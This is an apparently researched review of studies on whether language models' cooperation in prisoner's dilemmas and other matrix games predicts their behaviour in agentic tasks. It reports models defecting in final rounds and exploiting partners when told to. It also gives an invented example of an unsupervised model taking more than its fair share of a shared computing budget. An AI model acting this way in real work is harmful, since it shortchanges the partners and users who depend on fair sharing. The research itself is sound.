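# Whether language models' behavior in matrix games predicts cooperation in richer agentic settings

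## Matrix games and what it would mean to predict from them

Game theory is the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. Its simplest games are matrix games, in which each player has a few possible moves and a table lists what every player earns for each combination of moves. Social scientists have used such games since the 1950s to study when people cooperate. More recently, researchers have given the same games to large language models, the systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, because companies now let these models buy, negotiate and work with other models on people's behalf.

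Language models differ widely in how often they cooperate in matrix games. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation across providers and generations* (Affonso, 2026) reports cooperation rates (the share of decisions in which a model takes the cooperative action) from 1.5 to 71.5 percent across 25 models. Whether such a rate predicts how a model will treat the partners it works with depends on what the game measures, how far the work differs from the game, and what exactly the prediction has to get right.

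### The prisoner's dilemma

Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, two researchers at the Rand Corporation, had a pair of colleagues play the best-known matrix game a hundred times in a row in early 1950. The mathematician Albert Tucker supplied the story about two arrested accomplices that gave the game its name, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997). Two players choose at the same moment, with no way to bind each other to an agreement, whether to cooperate or defect. These are the payoffs in Affonso's version, with the row player's points first:

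| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the other player cooperates, defecting earns 5 points and cooperating earns 3. If the other player defects, defecting earns 1 and cooperating earns 0. Defecting earns more either way, so a player who wants points does not need to guess what the other will do. The other player can reason the same way, and the two end up with 1 point each when they could have had 3 each by both cooperating.

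Mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium of this game, meaning the only set of choices from which no player gains by changing only their own. It is also the only one of the four outcomes that is not Pareto optimal. An outcome is Pareto optimal if no player can do better without another doing worse. The 5/0 result is unfair but still Pareto optimal, because the exploited player can gain only at the exploiter's expense. A social dilemma is a situation in which each party gains by acting selfishly but all do worse if everyone does so, and the prisoner's dilemma is the two-player case.

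### What repetition changes

Now let the same two players meet again and again, with a probability *p* after each round that there will be another. Both follow a strategy that game theorists call grim trigger: cooperate until betrayed, then defect for good. A player who sticks to it against a partner who does the same earns 3 points every round, for an expected total of

3 + 3*p* + 3*p*² + … = 3/(1 − *p*).

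A player who defects in the first round earns 5 points once. After that the partner never cooperates again, the best reply to a permanent defector is to defect, and each later round brings 1 point. The expected total is 5 + *p*/(1 − *p*). Loyalty pays at least as well when

3/(1 − *p*) ≥ 5 + *p*/(1 − *p*),

and multiplying through by (1 − *p*) gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4*p*, or

*p* ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5.

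The numerator of that fraction is the one-time gain from betrayal, and the denominator is the drop from the betrayer's payoff to the payoff of mutual punishment. A 50% chance of another round can sustain cooperation, and a game with that chance lasts only two rounds on average.

The 0.5 threshold depends on the payoffs and the strategy. In *Playing repeated games with large language models* (Akata, Schulz and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4 and other models played a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 8 each for mutual cooperation, 5 each for mutual defection, and 10 for a lone defector, whose partner got 0. The same formula gives 0.4 for that game. A milder strategy needs a longer future to sustain cooperation. Tit for tat, which cooperates first and then copies the partner's last move, raises the threshold in the 3/1/5/0 game to two thirds, because a player who defects can restore cooperation by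 accepting 0 points for one round.

Passing the threshold only makes cooperation stable once it exists. Constant mutual defection is still an equilibrium, however likely the next round is. *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2016) pooled human experiments from 15 papers and found that many people defect even in games where cooperation could be an equilibrium. Cooperation rates were high only where cooperating was still worthwhile for a player unsure whether their partner would cooperate.

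A known last round removes this support for cooperation. If both players know that round ten is final, neither can be punished later for defecting in it, so both defect. Play in round nine then cannot affect round ten, so both defect in round nine too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. People mostly ignore this argument and, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, play long games of fixed length much as they play games with an uncertain end, except in the final few rounds. Akata and colleagues told their language models how many rounds there would be, as did Affonso. In those games a purely self-interested player with full foresight defects from round one, so a model that cooperates is departing from equilibrium play, whatever the reason.

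### Five other games

In the prisoner's dilemma, each player is tempted to defect rather than cooperate. In a coordination game, players gain by matching their choices or fitting them together. In the *stag hunt*, two hunters can catch a stag only together, but either can catch a hare alone. Suppose a shared stag is worth 4 to each hunter, a hare is worth 3, and hunting the stag alone yields 0. Both hunters prefer the stag, and if both hunt it, neither wants to switch. But a hunter who thinks the partner is equally likely to choose either animal expects 2 from hunting the stag and 3 from hunting a hare, so caution can leave both in the worse equilibrium. In the *battle of the sexes*, two players want to make the same choice but disagree about which. In the version by Akata and colleagues, matching on one option pays 10 to one player and 7 to the other, matching on the other option reverses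 those payoffs, and failing to match pays nothing. People who play it repeatedly often end up taking turns.

The other three games extend the social dilemma beyond a fixed pair. In a *public goods game*, each member of a group decides how much to put into a common pot, which the experimenter multiplies and splits equally. With four players and a doubled pot, each point contributed returns half a point to every player, so the contributor loses half a point while the group as a whole gains one. In a *shared-resource game*, players draw on a stock, such as fish in a lake, that regrows from whatever they leave. Each player gains by taking more, but the stock can collapse if everyone does. Because each catch affects later payoffs, no single payoff table describes the whole game. In a *donor game*, one player may give something up so that another receives more than the donor gave. Partners then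 change, so the recipient usually cannot repay the donor. Players may learn how a recipient treated others earlier, which allows indirect reciprocity, where a player's cooperation depends on whether the recipient cooperated with others.

### How a language model plays

Language models take text as input, so researchers have to turn the table into prose. Akata and colleagues wrote each cell as a sentence that gives both players' points for one pair of choices, such as Option J for you and Option F for the other player. They then added a record of earlier rounds and a question about which option the model chooses. After both players answered, a program calculated the points, added the result to each player's record and sent the longer text back, for ten rounds. The model needs no memory of its own because each prompt contains the rules and the record of earlier rounds.

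Affonso followed the same pattern, with neutral letters in place of "cooperate" and "defect". The pair of letters and the order of the options varied at random, because otherwise a model that favors the letter J, or whichever option comes first, might appear cooperative. The partner in such experiments can be a simple program such as tit for tat, a copy of the same model (self-play) or a different model (cross-play).

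In game theory, a payoff represents everything a player wants from an outcome. That assumption is lost when the game is put in a prompt, where the payoff is only a number in the text and the model receives nothing. A model that cooperates in the last round may be giving weight to the partner's points, failing to account for the round being the last, or continuing a pattern common in its training text. The recorded choice is the same in each case, but the behavior to expect in other settings depends on which explanation is correct.

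### What an agentic setting changes

van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, define agents as systems that act, observe the effects and use the feedback to adapt what they do next. An agentic language model, in their account, is a model plus a "harness", a program that keeps calling the model, runs the tools it asks for and returns the results. An agentic setting is then a task in which the model takes many steps, through conversation or software tools, without being handed a short list of moves. Picture two models repairing different parts of the same software while drawing on one budget of computing time. Six features separate this from the game in the table above.

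| Feature | Typical matrix game | Agentic setting |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | Lettered options and points | A job description in which nothing marks an action as selfish |
| Stakes | Points with no use outside the game | Money, data, or a user's unfinished work |
| Length | One round, or a stated number | Many steps, often with no fixed end |
| Partners | One anonymous player | People and other models, with different roles and powers |
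| Communication | Usually none | Free conversation, including promises and lies |
| Actions | Two moves, made simultaneously | An open set: wait, check, refuse, ask a supervisor, leave |

Some of these changes leave the incentives alone and test only whether the model reacts to surface details, while others create a different game. For example, the prisoner's dilemma could include a third move, walking away, that gives both players 2 points. Against a defector, walking away would earn 2 points and defecting only 1, so defection would no longer dominate and mutual defection would no longer be an equilibrium. A model that maximizes only its own points could defect every time in the two-move game and walk away from the same partner in the three-move game, with the same goal in both.

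When a model's behavior in a task doesn't match its behavior in a game, the model may be responding to the new setting, or the task may never have been a prisoner's dilemma. A researcher has to work out the task's payoffs before attributing the difference to the model, which is hard in open-ended work. Affonso planned conditions with cover stories and altered goals but did not run them at scale, and lists transfer to natural-language negotiation as untested.

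### Level, ranking and response

A matrix game could predict cooperation in a richer task in at least three ways. It could predict the *level* of cooperation, so that a model that cooperates in 70 percent of its moves in the game also cooperates about 70 percent of the time in the task. It could predict the *ranking* of models, so that whichever of two models cooperates more in the game also cooperates more in the task. Or it could predict the *response* to incentives, so that if a change in incentives makes a model more cooperative in the game, a matching change makes it more cooperative in the task.

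An invented example shows how these can differ. Three models play the prisoner's dilemma and then work in pairs on the shared computing budget, where cooperating means leaving the partner a fair share.

| Invented model | Cooperation in the game | Cooperation in the task |
|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 50% |
| B | 60% | 35% |
| C | 30% | 20% |

The ranking is the same in the game and the agentic setting, so a company that wants the most cooperative of the three models can run the game and correctly pick A. But if the company relies on the 90 percent figure and leaves A unsupervised, A will take more than its share of the budget half the time.

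Next, the researchers change the game by taking 3 points from anyone who defects against a cooperator. The payoff for doing so falls from 5 to 2, below the 3 for mutual cooperation, and the game becomes a kind of stag hunt. Model A still cooperates 90 percent of the time, while model C's cooperation rate rises from 30 to 95 percent. We can't tell from the table whether C would also overtake A at work if the company fined models for overdrawing the budget, because both of its columns come from a single set of incentives.

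In human experiments too, two groups can match in how often they cooperate without matching in how much they respond to a change in the game, and vice versa. Alvin Roth and Keith Murnighan reported in 1978 that first-round cooperation rose from 19 to 36 percent when the chance of another round rose from about 0.1 to about 0.9. Dal Bó and Fréchette used later experiments to estimate what people would do with the same payoffs. For people playing their first repeated game, the estimates were 49 and 62 percent. These levels are much higher than in 1978, but the increase is similar. The gap in level may be because Roth and Murnighan's subjects faced programmed opponents and competed for a single prize. For people in their fifteenth game, the estimates were 20 and 81 percent. The lower figure nearly matches the 1978 result, but the increase is more than three times as large, so comparing these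 two groups only where another round was unlikely would have missed the difference.

Each claim therefore needs its own kind of test. Testing the claim about level requires a measure of cooperation in the task that is comparable with the one in the game. This is difficult because every move in a ten-move game is a chance to cooperate, while a software agent may take hundreds of steps of which only four affect anyone else, so the researcher has to decide which steps to count. With a comparable measure, even a single model can refute the claim, given enough runs to estimate both rates precisely.

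Comparing rankings from matrix games and richer settings requires many models. Three models will rank in the same order in both settings by chance one time in six, but with five models the odds drop to one in 120. These odds overstate the evidence when several models come from one developer, since models trained in similar ways may resemble each other in both settings. Ten models from two companies can amount to little more than one comparison. Stronger models may also simply do better at everything, so a game score should count as a measure of cooperation only if it still orders the models correctly after the researcher accounts for general ability.

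To test whether a model's response to incentives in a matrix game predicts its response in a richer task, the researcher has to change the same incentive in both, hold the rest fixed, and compare the shifts in behavior. Adding more models to a correlation doesn't help, and one model could be enough for a first test. Matching the incentive changes is hard because 3 points off a score and a fine on computing time have no common unit. At a minimum, the two shifts should go in the same direction, and making the incentive change larger should not weaken the effect in one setting while strengthening it in the other.

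## How language models play repeated prisoner's dilemmas and coordination games

### GPT-4 and its contemporaries

Akata and colleagues released the first version of their study in May 2023, two years before its journal publication, and newer models have since replaced the ones they tested. They had GPT-4, two older OpenAI models, Claude 2 and Llama 2 play 1,224 games of ten rounds each, covering six families of two-player, two-option games. GPT-4 did best overall. In games of the prisoner's dilemma type, it earned 87 percent of the points it could have earned if its partner had always made the choice best for GPT-4, and in the family that includes battle of the sexes, it earned 80 percent.

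GPT-4's choices in the prisoner's dilemma depended on its partner's earlier moves. It cooperated in all ten rounds with a program that always cooperates and with a copy of itself. When its partner was a program that defects only in round one, GPT-4 cooperated in that round and defected in the other nine. It earned 90 points and its partner earned 10, whereas if it had kept cooperating, it would have earned 72 and its partner 82. A single defection by its partner therefore lowered GPT-4's cooperation rate from 100 percent to 10 percent.

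GPT-4 still refused to forgive when given new option labels, a different order of options, two cover stories and longer games. It did forgive when told that players sometimes make mistakes. Akata and colleagues call GPT-4 selfish as well as unforgiving, but the evidence for selfishness is mixed. GPT-4 earned 80 points against the program that always cooperates, when it could have earned 100 by defecting. But when told that its partner would defect once and otherwise cooperate, GPT-4 defected in every round.

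In battle of the sexes, GPT-4 met a program that alternated between the two options, as people often do. GPT-4 chose its own preferred option every time, so the two matched in only half the rounds, and it averaged 5 points a round instead of the 8.5 it would have earned by taking turns. But when the researchers asked GPT-4 for the partner's next move, it predicted the move correctly from round five on, and from round three when the prompt made it an observer of two other players. When they asked for that prediction before each choice, GPT-4 began to alternate from round five. In games with 195 people, the version of GPT-4 that predicted first matched its partners more often in battle of the sexes, and mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma rose slightly. People who played that version also scored higher than people who played the ordinary GPT-4 in battle of the sexes, but not in the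 prisoner's dilemma.

In *Nicer Than Humans* (Fontana, Pierri and Aiello, 2024), Llama 2, Llama 3 and GPT-3.5 played 100-round prisoner's dilemmas against a program that cooperated at random with a fixed probability, which the researchers varied from 0 to 100 percent. The program didn't react to the models' moves, so defecting earned more at every probability. All three models still cooperated more as the program did. Llama 3 cooperated in less than 30 percent of rounds until the program cooperated every time, then in nearly 100 percent. Llama 2 almost never cooperated until the program did so about 40 percent of the time, and its cooperation rose steeply as the program's rate went from 60 to 70 percent. GPT-3.5 was the most cooperative of the three when the program rarely cooperated, at 20 to 40 percent of rounds, but it never reached full cooperation and was less cooperative than Llama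 3 when the program always cooperated.

Llama 2's behavior also changed over long games in a way that a ten-round experiment would have missed. Against a program that always defects, the model switched to defection within five to ten rounds. When the prompt contained the full record of play, it then drifted back toward cooperation, and after round 50 it cooperated every time. The drift disappeared when Fontana and colleagues showed the model only the last ten rounds.

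### An average over ten games

Affonso's study tested 25 models from seven developers on 38 games and found that the models differed much more in how often they cooperated than in how often they coordinated. Coordination rates ranged from 62 to 85 percent, while cooperation rates ranged from 1.5 percent for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.6. Affonso's explanation is that all developers train on much the same logical and mathematical text, which makes their models similarly competent, but each developer shapes social behavior differently.

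The two measures are coarser than their names suggest. A figure in the paper labels the cooperation rates as prisoner's dilemma rates, but they average over ten games, of which only four are prisoner's dilemmas. Three are public goods games, and one is a shared-resource game. The other two are the diner's dilemma, in which a group splits a restaurant bill equally and each guest is tempted to order the expensive dish, and the El Farol bar problem, in which each player decides whether to visit a bar that is worth visiting only if fewer than 60 percent of the others turn up. It is hard to say which choice in the bar problem is cooperative. The prisoner's dilemmas also differ from one another. In the harshest, a lone defector earns 7 points, while two cooperators earn 3 each. Two players who took turns exploiting each other would average 3.5 points, more than two steady cooperators, but would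 score as only 50 percent cooperative.

The coordination rate counts rounds in which both players made the same choice, so two players in a stag hunt who both choose hare score the same as two who both choose stag. The average also includes matching pennies, in which one player wins by matching and the other by not matching, and random play produces a match half the time. Coordination scores can therefore be similar even when models differ greatly in the behavior GPT-4 struggled with, such as taking turns with a partner who prefers a different outcome.

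### How partners shape a cooperation rate

Affonso's 25 models faced two different sets of partners. Sixteen models, mostly smaller and cheaper, played each other, copies of themselves and a set of simple programs, with five trials for every pairing and game. The nine frontier models, their developers' most capable, played only the programs, with one trial each. The programs included tit for tat, grim trigger, one that always cooperates and one that always defects.

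Affonso also reports how often each model cooperated right after its partner cooperated and right after its partner defected. The last column below gives the share of partners' earlier moves that were cooperative, calculated from Affonso's counts.

| Model | Cooperation rate | After partner cooperates | After partner defects | Partners' cooperative moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 71.5% | 92.8% | 4.5% | 72% |
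| Gemini 3 Flash | 56.8% | 83.6% | 0.3% | 62% |
| GPT-5.4 | 48.4% | 64.8% | 4.8% | 66% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 39.8% | 68.5% | 5.1% | 50% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 36.6% | 50.7% | 22.8% | 53% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 19.9% | 14.3% | 22.2% | 37% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 1.5% | 2.1% | 1.0% | 31% |

Most of these models reciprocate, so their average depends heavily on whom they meet. If partners cooperate in a share *q* of rounds, a model's expected cooperation rate after the first round is

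*q* × (rate after cooperation) + (1 − *q*) × (rate after defection).

For Opus 4.6 this gives 0.724 × 92.8 + 0.276 × 4.5 = 68.4 percent. Opus 4.6 always cooperated in round one, and adding that round brings the figure to within a tenth of a point of the published 71.5. Now give Opus 4.6 the partners that Haiku 4.5 had, and the other way round:

| | Partners cooperate 72% of the time | Partners cooperate 50% of the time |
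|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 68.4% | 48.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 51.0% | 36.9% |

The two models' cooperation rates differ by 31.5 points with their actual partners. With equal partners the gap is 17.4 or 11.9 points, so roughly half of it comes from differences in who they played. Affonso interprets the gap as a sign that Anthropic's training makes its more capable models more cooperative. That may be true, but the effect is a good deal smaller than the published rates imply. Adjusting for partners overcorrects slightly, because some partners respond to the model. Tit for tat cooperates more with a player who cooperates, so Opus 4.6's partners were more cooperative partly because it cooperated with them. Separating the models' own behavior from the effect of their partners would take an experiment in which both models play the same set of programs.

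The mix of partners can also change how models rank. DeepSeek R1 is less responsive than Opus 4.6 and cooperates far more often after a defection. By the same formula, R1 would cooperate more than Opus 4.6 if partners cooperated in less than about 30 percent of rounds, but GPT-5 Nano would stay at the bottom with practically any mix of partners. Models therefore still differ enormously, but the ratio of 48 between the highest and lowest rates is specific to this set of games and opponents. Against constant defectors, Opus 4.6 would cooperate 4.5 percent of the time after round one and GPT-5 Nano 1 percent.

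The Gemini 3 models almost never cooperate right after a defection, and Affonso calls them grudge-holders, similar to grim trigger. Tit for tat also never cooperates right after a defection, so this pattern alone doesn't show which strategy the models follow. To find out, a researcher has to observe what the model does after its partner returns to cooperating, as Akata and colleagues did with their program that defects once.

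### Asking for each response separately

Pal, Mallela and colleagues (2026), in *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models*, avoided the problem of unequal partners by using no partner in their main experiment. They described either the first round or a round following one of the four possible outcomes, and asked the model what it would do next. They repeated this 50 times for each of the five situations. The payoffs were the usual 3, 1, 5 and 0.

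Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Llama 3.3 70B all cooperated every time after mutual cooperation, so they would be nearly impossible to tell apart when playing with a cooperative partner. They diverged after other outcomes. GPT-4o played grim trigger, defecting whenever either player had defected. Claude Sonnet 4 defected only when it had just cooperated and its partner had defected, and it went back to cooperating after mutual defection.

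Because of that last habit, a partner can defect against Claude Sonnet 4 in every round and lose nothing on average. Claude Sonnet 4 cooperates in the first round and scores 0, defects in the second and scores 1, and keeps alternating. The partner scores 5 and 1 in turn, for an average of 3, the same as under steady mutual cooperation. If the game could end after any round, the partner does slightly better by defecting, because the 5 comes first. Against GPT-4o, the same partner would score 5 once and 1 per round from then on.

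Pal and colleagues also told the models how likely the game was to end after each round, with probabilities from 1 to 50 percent. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 cooperated less in some situations as the end became more likely, while Claude Sonnet 4 and Llama 3.3 did not react. Their lack of reaction is only weak evidence of poor judgment, because the chance of another round never fell below 50 percent, which is still enough for grim trigger to sustain cooperation with these payoffs. Changing the payoffs produced larger differences. As cooperating meant giving up more of a player's own payoff, GPT-5 moved toward constant defection, while Claude Sonnet 4 kept its strategy until cooperation no longer brought any joint benefit. Adding a single sentence of instruction had a stronger effect than either change. All five models switched to defecting when told to exploit the other agent as much as possible,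 and four of the five cooperated unconditionally when told to be a saint.

Changing partners after every round also shortens the time a pair plays together. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) compares people with five families of mostly small models, using both fixed and shuffled partners. People cooperated in 56.1 percent of decisions with a fixed partner and 28.5 percent with shuffled ones. Qwen cooperated every time in both cases, Gemma dropped only from 93 to 88 percent, and Phi rose from 28 to 50 percent when partners were shuffled. Phi's rate with fixed partners is almost the same as the human rate with shuffled ones, but that similarity doesn't show how either responds to the change.

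Llama 3.3 70B behaved very differently in Affonso's study and that of Pal and colleagues. In Affonso's, it cooperated in 14.3 percent of rounds after its partner had cooperated and somewhat more often after a defection, an odd pattern that would reward partners for defecting. In Pal and colleagues', it cooperated in 99 of 100 decisions after the other player had cooperated. Affonso averaged over ten games, sampled the model's answers with more randomness, and shuffled the option letters and their order. Pal and colleagues used one game and settings that make answers nearly deterministic, and in their main prompt the cooperative option was always L and always came first. A preference for L can't fully explain their result, since Llama also chose R in many situations. Whatever the cause, a forecast based on Affonso's results would have been badly wrong about this model's play in another simple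 matrix game, even with no tools, conversation or money involved.

### When the last round is known

Affonso's models played games with a known end at round ten, and their responses to it differed widely. The rates below are averages over all cooperation games and partners.

| Model | Round 1 | Round 9 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 55.6% | 56.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 60.9% | 32.2% |
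| Gemini 3 Pro | 86.9% | 54.1% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 89.7% | 47.1% | 1.5% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2.4% | 1.3% | 0.5% |

Gemini 3 Pro's pattern of cooperating for nine rounds and defecting in the tenth scores highest against tit for tat. In the standard game, it earns 9 × 3 + 5 = 32 points, compared with 30 for cooperating throughout and 14 for defecting from the start. Reasoning backward from the last round all the way to the first would lead to defection from round one, so Gemini 3 Pro's play apparently accounts for the final round but not for a partner that does the same.

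Affonso suggests that cooperation has become an end in itself for the Claude models that keep cooperating through round ten, citing how often their written reasoning mentions fairness. The paper also allows that these models may just not reason backward from the end. The cooperation rates can't distinguish between these explanations, because a model that copies its partner and ignores the round number would also show no change from round nine to round ten. Sonnet 4.5's rate nearly halves between those rounds, which is also hard to reconcile with a simple explanation based on Anthropic's training.

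Pal and colleagues had their five models play each other in games of "at least" ten rounds and in games of exactly ten. Every model cooperated in every round of the open-ended games. In the fixed-length games, four models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, still did, but GPT-5 always defected in round ten and never before. de Melo, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation*, found the same spread in newer models. In twenty-round games against scripted partners, the behavior of Claude 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2 at the end ranged from continued cooperation to systematic last-round defection.

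An average cooperation rate almost completely hides defection in the final round. A model that defects only in the last round of every ten-round game still has a cooperation rate of 90 percent. In work with a clear final step, such as a last payment or the handover of shared data, that last decision may be the one that matters.

### What winning a tournament measures

Tit for tat won the prisoner's dilemma tournament for computer programs that the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran in 1980. In *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models*, Singh, Radhakrishna and Gulwani (2025) tested language models against 240 strategies from that tournament and its successors. Games either lasted 50 rounds or had a 5 percent chance of ending after each round. The models matched or outperformed the best classical strategies. They tended to open with cooperation, retaliate against defection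 and forgive some of it.

A good tournament result is a doubtful sign of a cooperative model, however, because it depends heavily on the scoring. Singh and colleagues report wins as well as points. A player that always defects can never lose a match, while tit for tat can never win one because it never earns more than its partner. Tit for tat succeeds on total points by getting many partners to cooperate. The prompt also named the game and called the options "cooperate" and "defect", so a model could draw on decades of published advice about exactly this kind of tournament. Singh and colleagues are also inconsistent about whether models or people adapt faster when a partner switches strategy. They report 3.7 rounds for models and 5.4 for people in a table, but describe the models as slower in the introduction. Only ten people took part.

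Pal and colleagues ran smaller tournaments among the strategies of their five models, and Claude Sonnet 4's forgiving strategy won 12 of 15. None of the strategies always defected, and a partner that did could easily exploit Claude's.

### Changes between model generations

Affonso reports that cooperation fell from 50.3 to 1.5 percent across OpenAI's generations but rose from 8.3 to 56.8 percent across Google's. However, the OpenAI sequence includes models of different sizes from the same generation (GPT-4.1 Mini and GPT-4.1 Nano, and GPT-5 Mini and GPT-5 Nano). The pattern is less clear when Affonso's rates are sorted by product line.

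| Product line | Cooperation rate, older to newer |
|---|---|
| GPT Mini | 4o Mini 50.3%, 4.1 Mini 38.5%, 5 Mini 6.3% |
| GPT Nano | 4.1 Nano 15.1%, 5 Nano 1.5% |
| GPT, full size | 4.1 53.7%, 5.3 23.0%, 5.4 48.4% |
| Gemini Flash | 2.0 8.3%, 2.5 28.5%, 3 56.8% |
| Gemini Pro | 3 56.2%, 3.1 35.7% |
| Claude Sonnet | 4.5 69.0%, 4.6 70.9% |
| Claude Opus | 4.5 70.4%, 4.6 71.5% |

The trends hold for the small models, which all played in the same pool. Among the full-size models, cooperation doesn't consistently rise or fall from one version to the next. GPT-5.4 cooperated about twice as often as GPT-5.3, while Gemini 3.1 Pro's cooperation rate was 20 points lower than Gemini 3 Pro's. Each frontier model played only 56 to 90 cooperation games, but in both pairs the 95 percent confidence intervals don't overlap. The Claude models' rates barely changed, though the table covers only one version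 change in each Claude line. A company that measured one version and then upgraded could have seen cooperation halve, double or stay about the same.

*Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (Zúñiga Bolívar, 2026) seems at first to find much more stability. Each model wrote 25 aggressive, 25 cooperative and 25 neutral complete strategies, which then ran as programs. Each simulation started with four agents of each attitude, and the attitudes that earned more spread until one had taken over. With the basic prompt, cooperation took over in 53 percent of runs for both GPT-5.4 Mini and the older ChatGPT-4o, and in 49 percent for both Claude Sonnet 4.6 and its predecessor Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

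These numbers measure something different from Affonso's, so the two sets of results don't conflict. The researcher assigned the attitudes, so the outcome depends on how well each kind of strategy performs, and a model whose aggressive strategies perform poorly will look cooperative. GPT-5.4 Mini's aggressive strategies earned about 1.05 points a round, compared with 1.81 for ChatGPT-4o's. When GPT-5.4 Mini revised its own strategies, cooperation took over in 70 percent of runs, the highest share in the study. Zúñiga Bolívar ranks it as the most cooperative of the four newer models, but a company could learn little from its score about how it behaves when nobody has assigned it an attitude.

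How models respond to payoffs and partners can change between generations even when their overall level of cooperation does not. de Melo and colleagues included a control game in which cooperating always earns more for both players. Claude 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2 almost always cooperated in it, whereas Claude 3.5, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o often did not, which suggests that the older models were partly reacting to how the game looked rather than to its payoffs. The newer models also relied more consistently on the partner's past play and stated reputation. The two groups differ in training data, size, safety tuning and ability to reason at length before answering, so the comparison doesn't show which of these differences caused the change.

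*CoopEval*, a comparison of ways to sustain cooperation among language models, found that recent models consistently defect in single-round dilemmas, so much of the cooperation that newer models show may depend on meeting the partner again. The latest versions tested in any of these experiments are Claude 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, and all three already have successors. Those successors need to be tested separately, because results differed by 20 points or more between neighboring versions at two of the three developers.

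## Whether a cooperative choice is a fixed habit or a response to incentives

A model may cooperate because it has calculated that cooperating gives it a higher payoff, or because it usually cooperates when a prompt looks a certain way. A calculated choice should change when the payoffs change. A habit should persist despite that change and reappear wherever the same cues do, such as the word "cooperate" or a target that divides evenly among the players. Suppose a model shares a computing budget fairly with its partner. If certain words trigger the sharing, the model may stop when a task describes the budget in technical terms. If the model shares to avoid retaliation, it may stop once the partner can no longer retaliate.

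Concern for the other players is a third possible cause of cooperation, and in most games it leads to the same choices as a cooperative default. Telling the two apart requires a situation in which cooperating lowers the player's own payoff and helps nobody.

### A game in which contributing can be pointless

*Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) uses a game that contains such situations. Six players start with 40 units each. In each of ten rounds, every player puts 0, 2 or 4 units into a shared pool, and everyone then sees all six contributions. If the pool reaches 120 by the end, the players keep whatever they did not contribute. If it falls short, a lottery wipes out everyone's savings with probability *p*. Nobody gets their contributions back in either case.

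If the players split the target equally, each contributes 20 units, or 2 per round, and is certain to keep the remaining 20. If nobody contributes, each player keeps 40 × (1 − *p*) on average.

| Risk of losing everything | Everyone keeps everything | Everyone pays the fair share |
|---|---|---|
| *p* = 0 | 40 | 20 |
| *p* = 0.1 | 36 | 20 |
| *p* = 0.5 | 20 | 20 |
| *p* = 0.9 | 4 | 20 |

Players who care only about average earnings do best by contributing nothing when the risk *p* is below 50 percent and by reaching the target when it is above. Above 50 percent, the game resembles a stag hunt. If the other five contribute their share, a player who stops contributing gives up a certain 20 units for an expected 40 × (1 − *p*), which is less. But if the others contribute nothing, one player can't reach the target alone, because each can add at most 40 units to the pool.

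At zero risk the savings are safe whatever happens, so a contribution only wastes money. Neither fear of loss nor concern for the group can justify it. The same is true once the pool has reached 120 or can no longer reach it.

### Contributions at different levels of risk

Huynh and colleagues tested one model from each of five developers, choosing the kind that a company might deploy in large numbers. Six copies of the same model played ten games at each of 11 risk levels. The usual prompt did not include a goal for the player. Another version began with the instruction that only the model's own final cash mattered. The table shows the average contribution per player, out of 40.

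| Model | No goal: *p* = 0 | *p* = 0.1 | *p* = 0.9 | Selfish goal: *p* = 0 | *p* = 0.1 | *p* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 20.6 | 21.2 | 0.3 | 19.8 | 20.2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 20.0 | 20.0 | 1.4 | 20.2 | 20.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 20.0 | 19.8 | 0.2 | 7.7 | 20.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 18.4 | 18.4 | 4.8 | 6.4 | 10.1 |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 31.9 | 38.2 | 36.7 | 36.7 | 38.7 |

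When given no stated goal, four models contributed nearly the same amount at 10 percent risk as at 90 percent. Grok 4.20 contributed more at 90 percent, but the increase mostly disappeared when Huynh and colleagues repeated the experiment. In an earlier human experiment with the same rules, groups reached the target in half of the games at 90 percent risk and in none at 10 percent.

A very cautious player might also contribute the same amount at every risk above zero, because they would give up 20 units to remove even a 10 percent chance of ending up with nothing. Huynh and colleagues calculated that preferring the fair share at 10 percent risk takes a score of at least 0.85 on a standard scale of risk aversion. A score of 0 means caring only about average earnings, and a score of 1 means valuing money by its logarithm, which makes any chance of losing everything unacceptable. Of the five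 models, only GPT-5.6 Luna made contributions under the usual prompt that fit this explanation, since it paid nothing at zero risk.

The prompt mentioned twice that the target works out to 2 units per player per round. Deleting these hints did not noticeably lower any model's average contribution. Qwen3-235B's average rose from 18.4 to 34.7, so the hints had apparently been reducing its contributions.

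Stating the selfish goal had a much larger effect at zero risk. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite almost stopped contributing, so both could act on the fact that contributing was pointless once the prompt gave them a selfish goal. At 10 percent risk they still contributed the full fair share. Only GPT-5.6 Luna moved from low contributions at low risk to the fair share at high risk. Its low contributions were wasted, because six players contributing 7.7 units each put only about 46 into the pool, far short of the 120 needed for any protection.

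Huynh and colleagues tested only one wording of the selfish goal, and only in self-play. They never told models to maximize the group's earnings, so it is unclear how much of the effect came from having any goal and how much from the goal being selfish.

### Correct answers that did not change play

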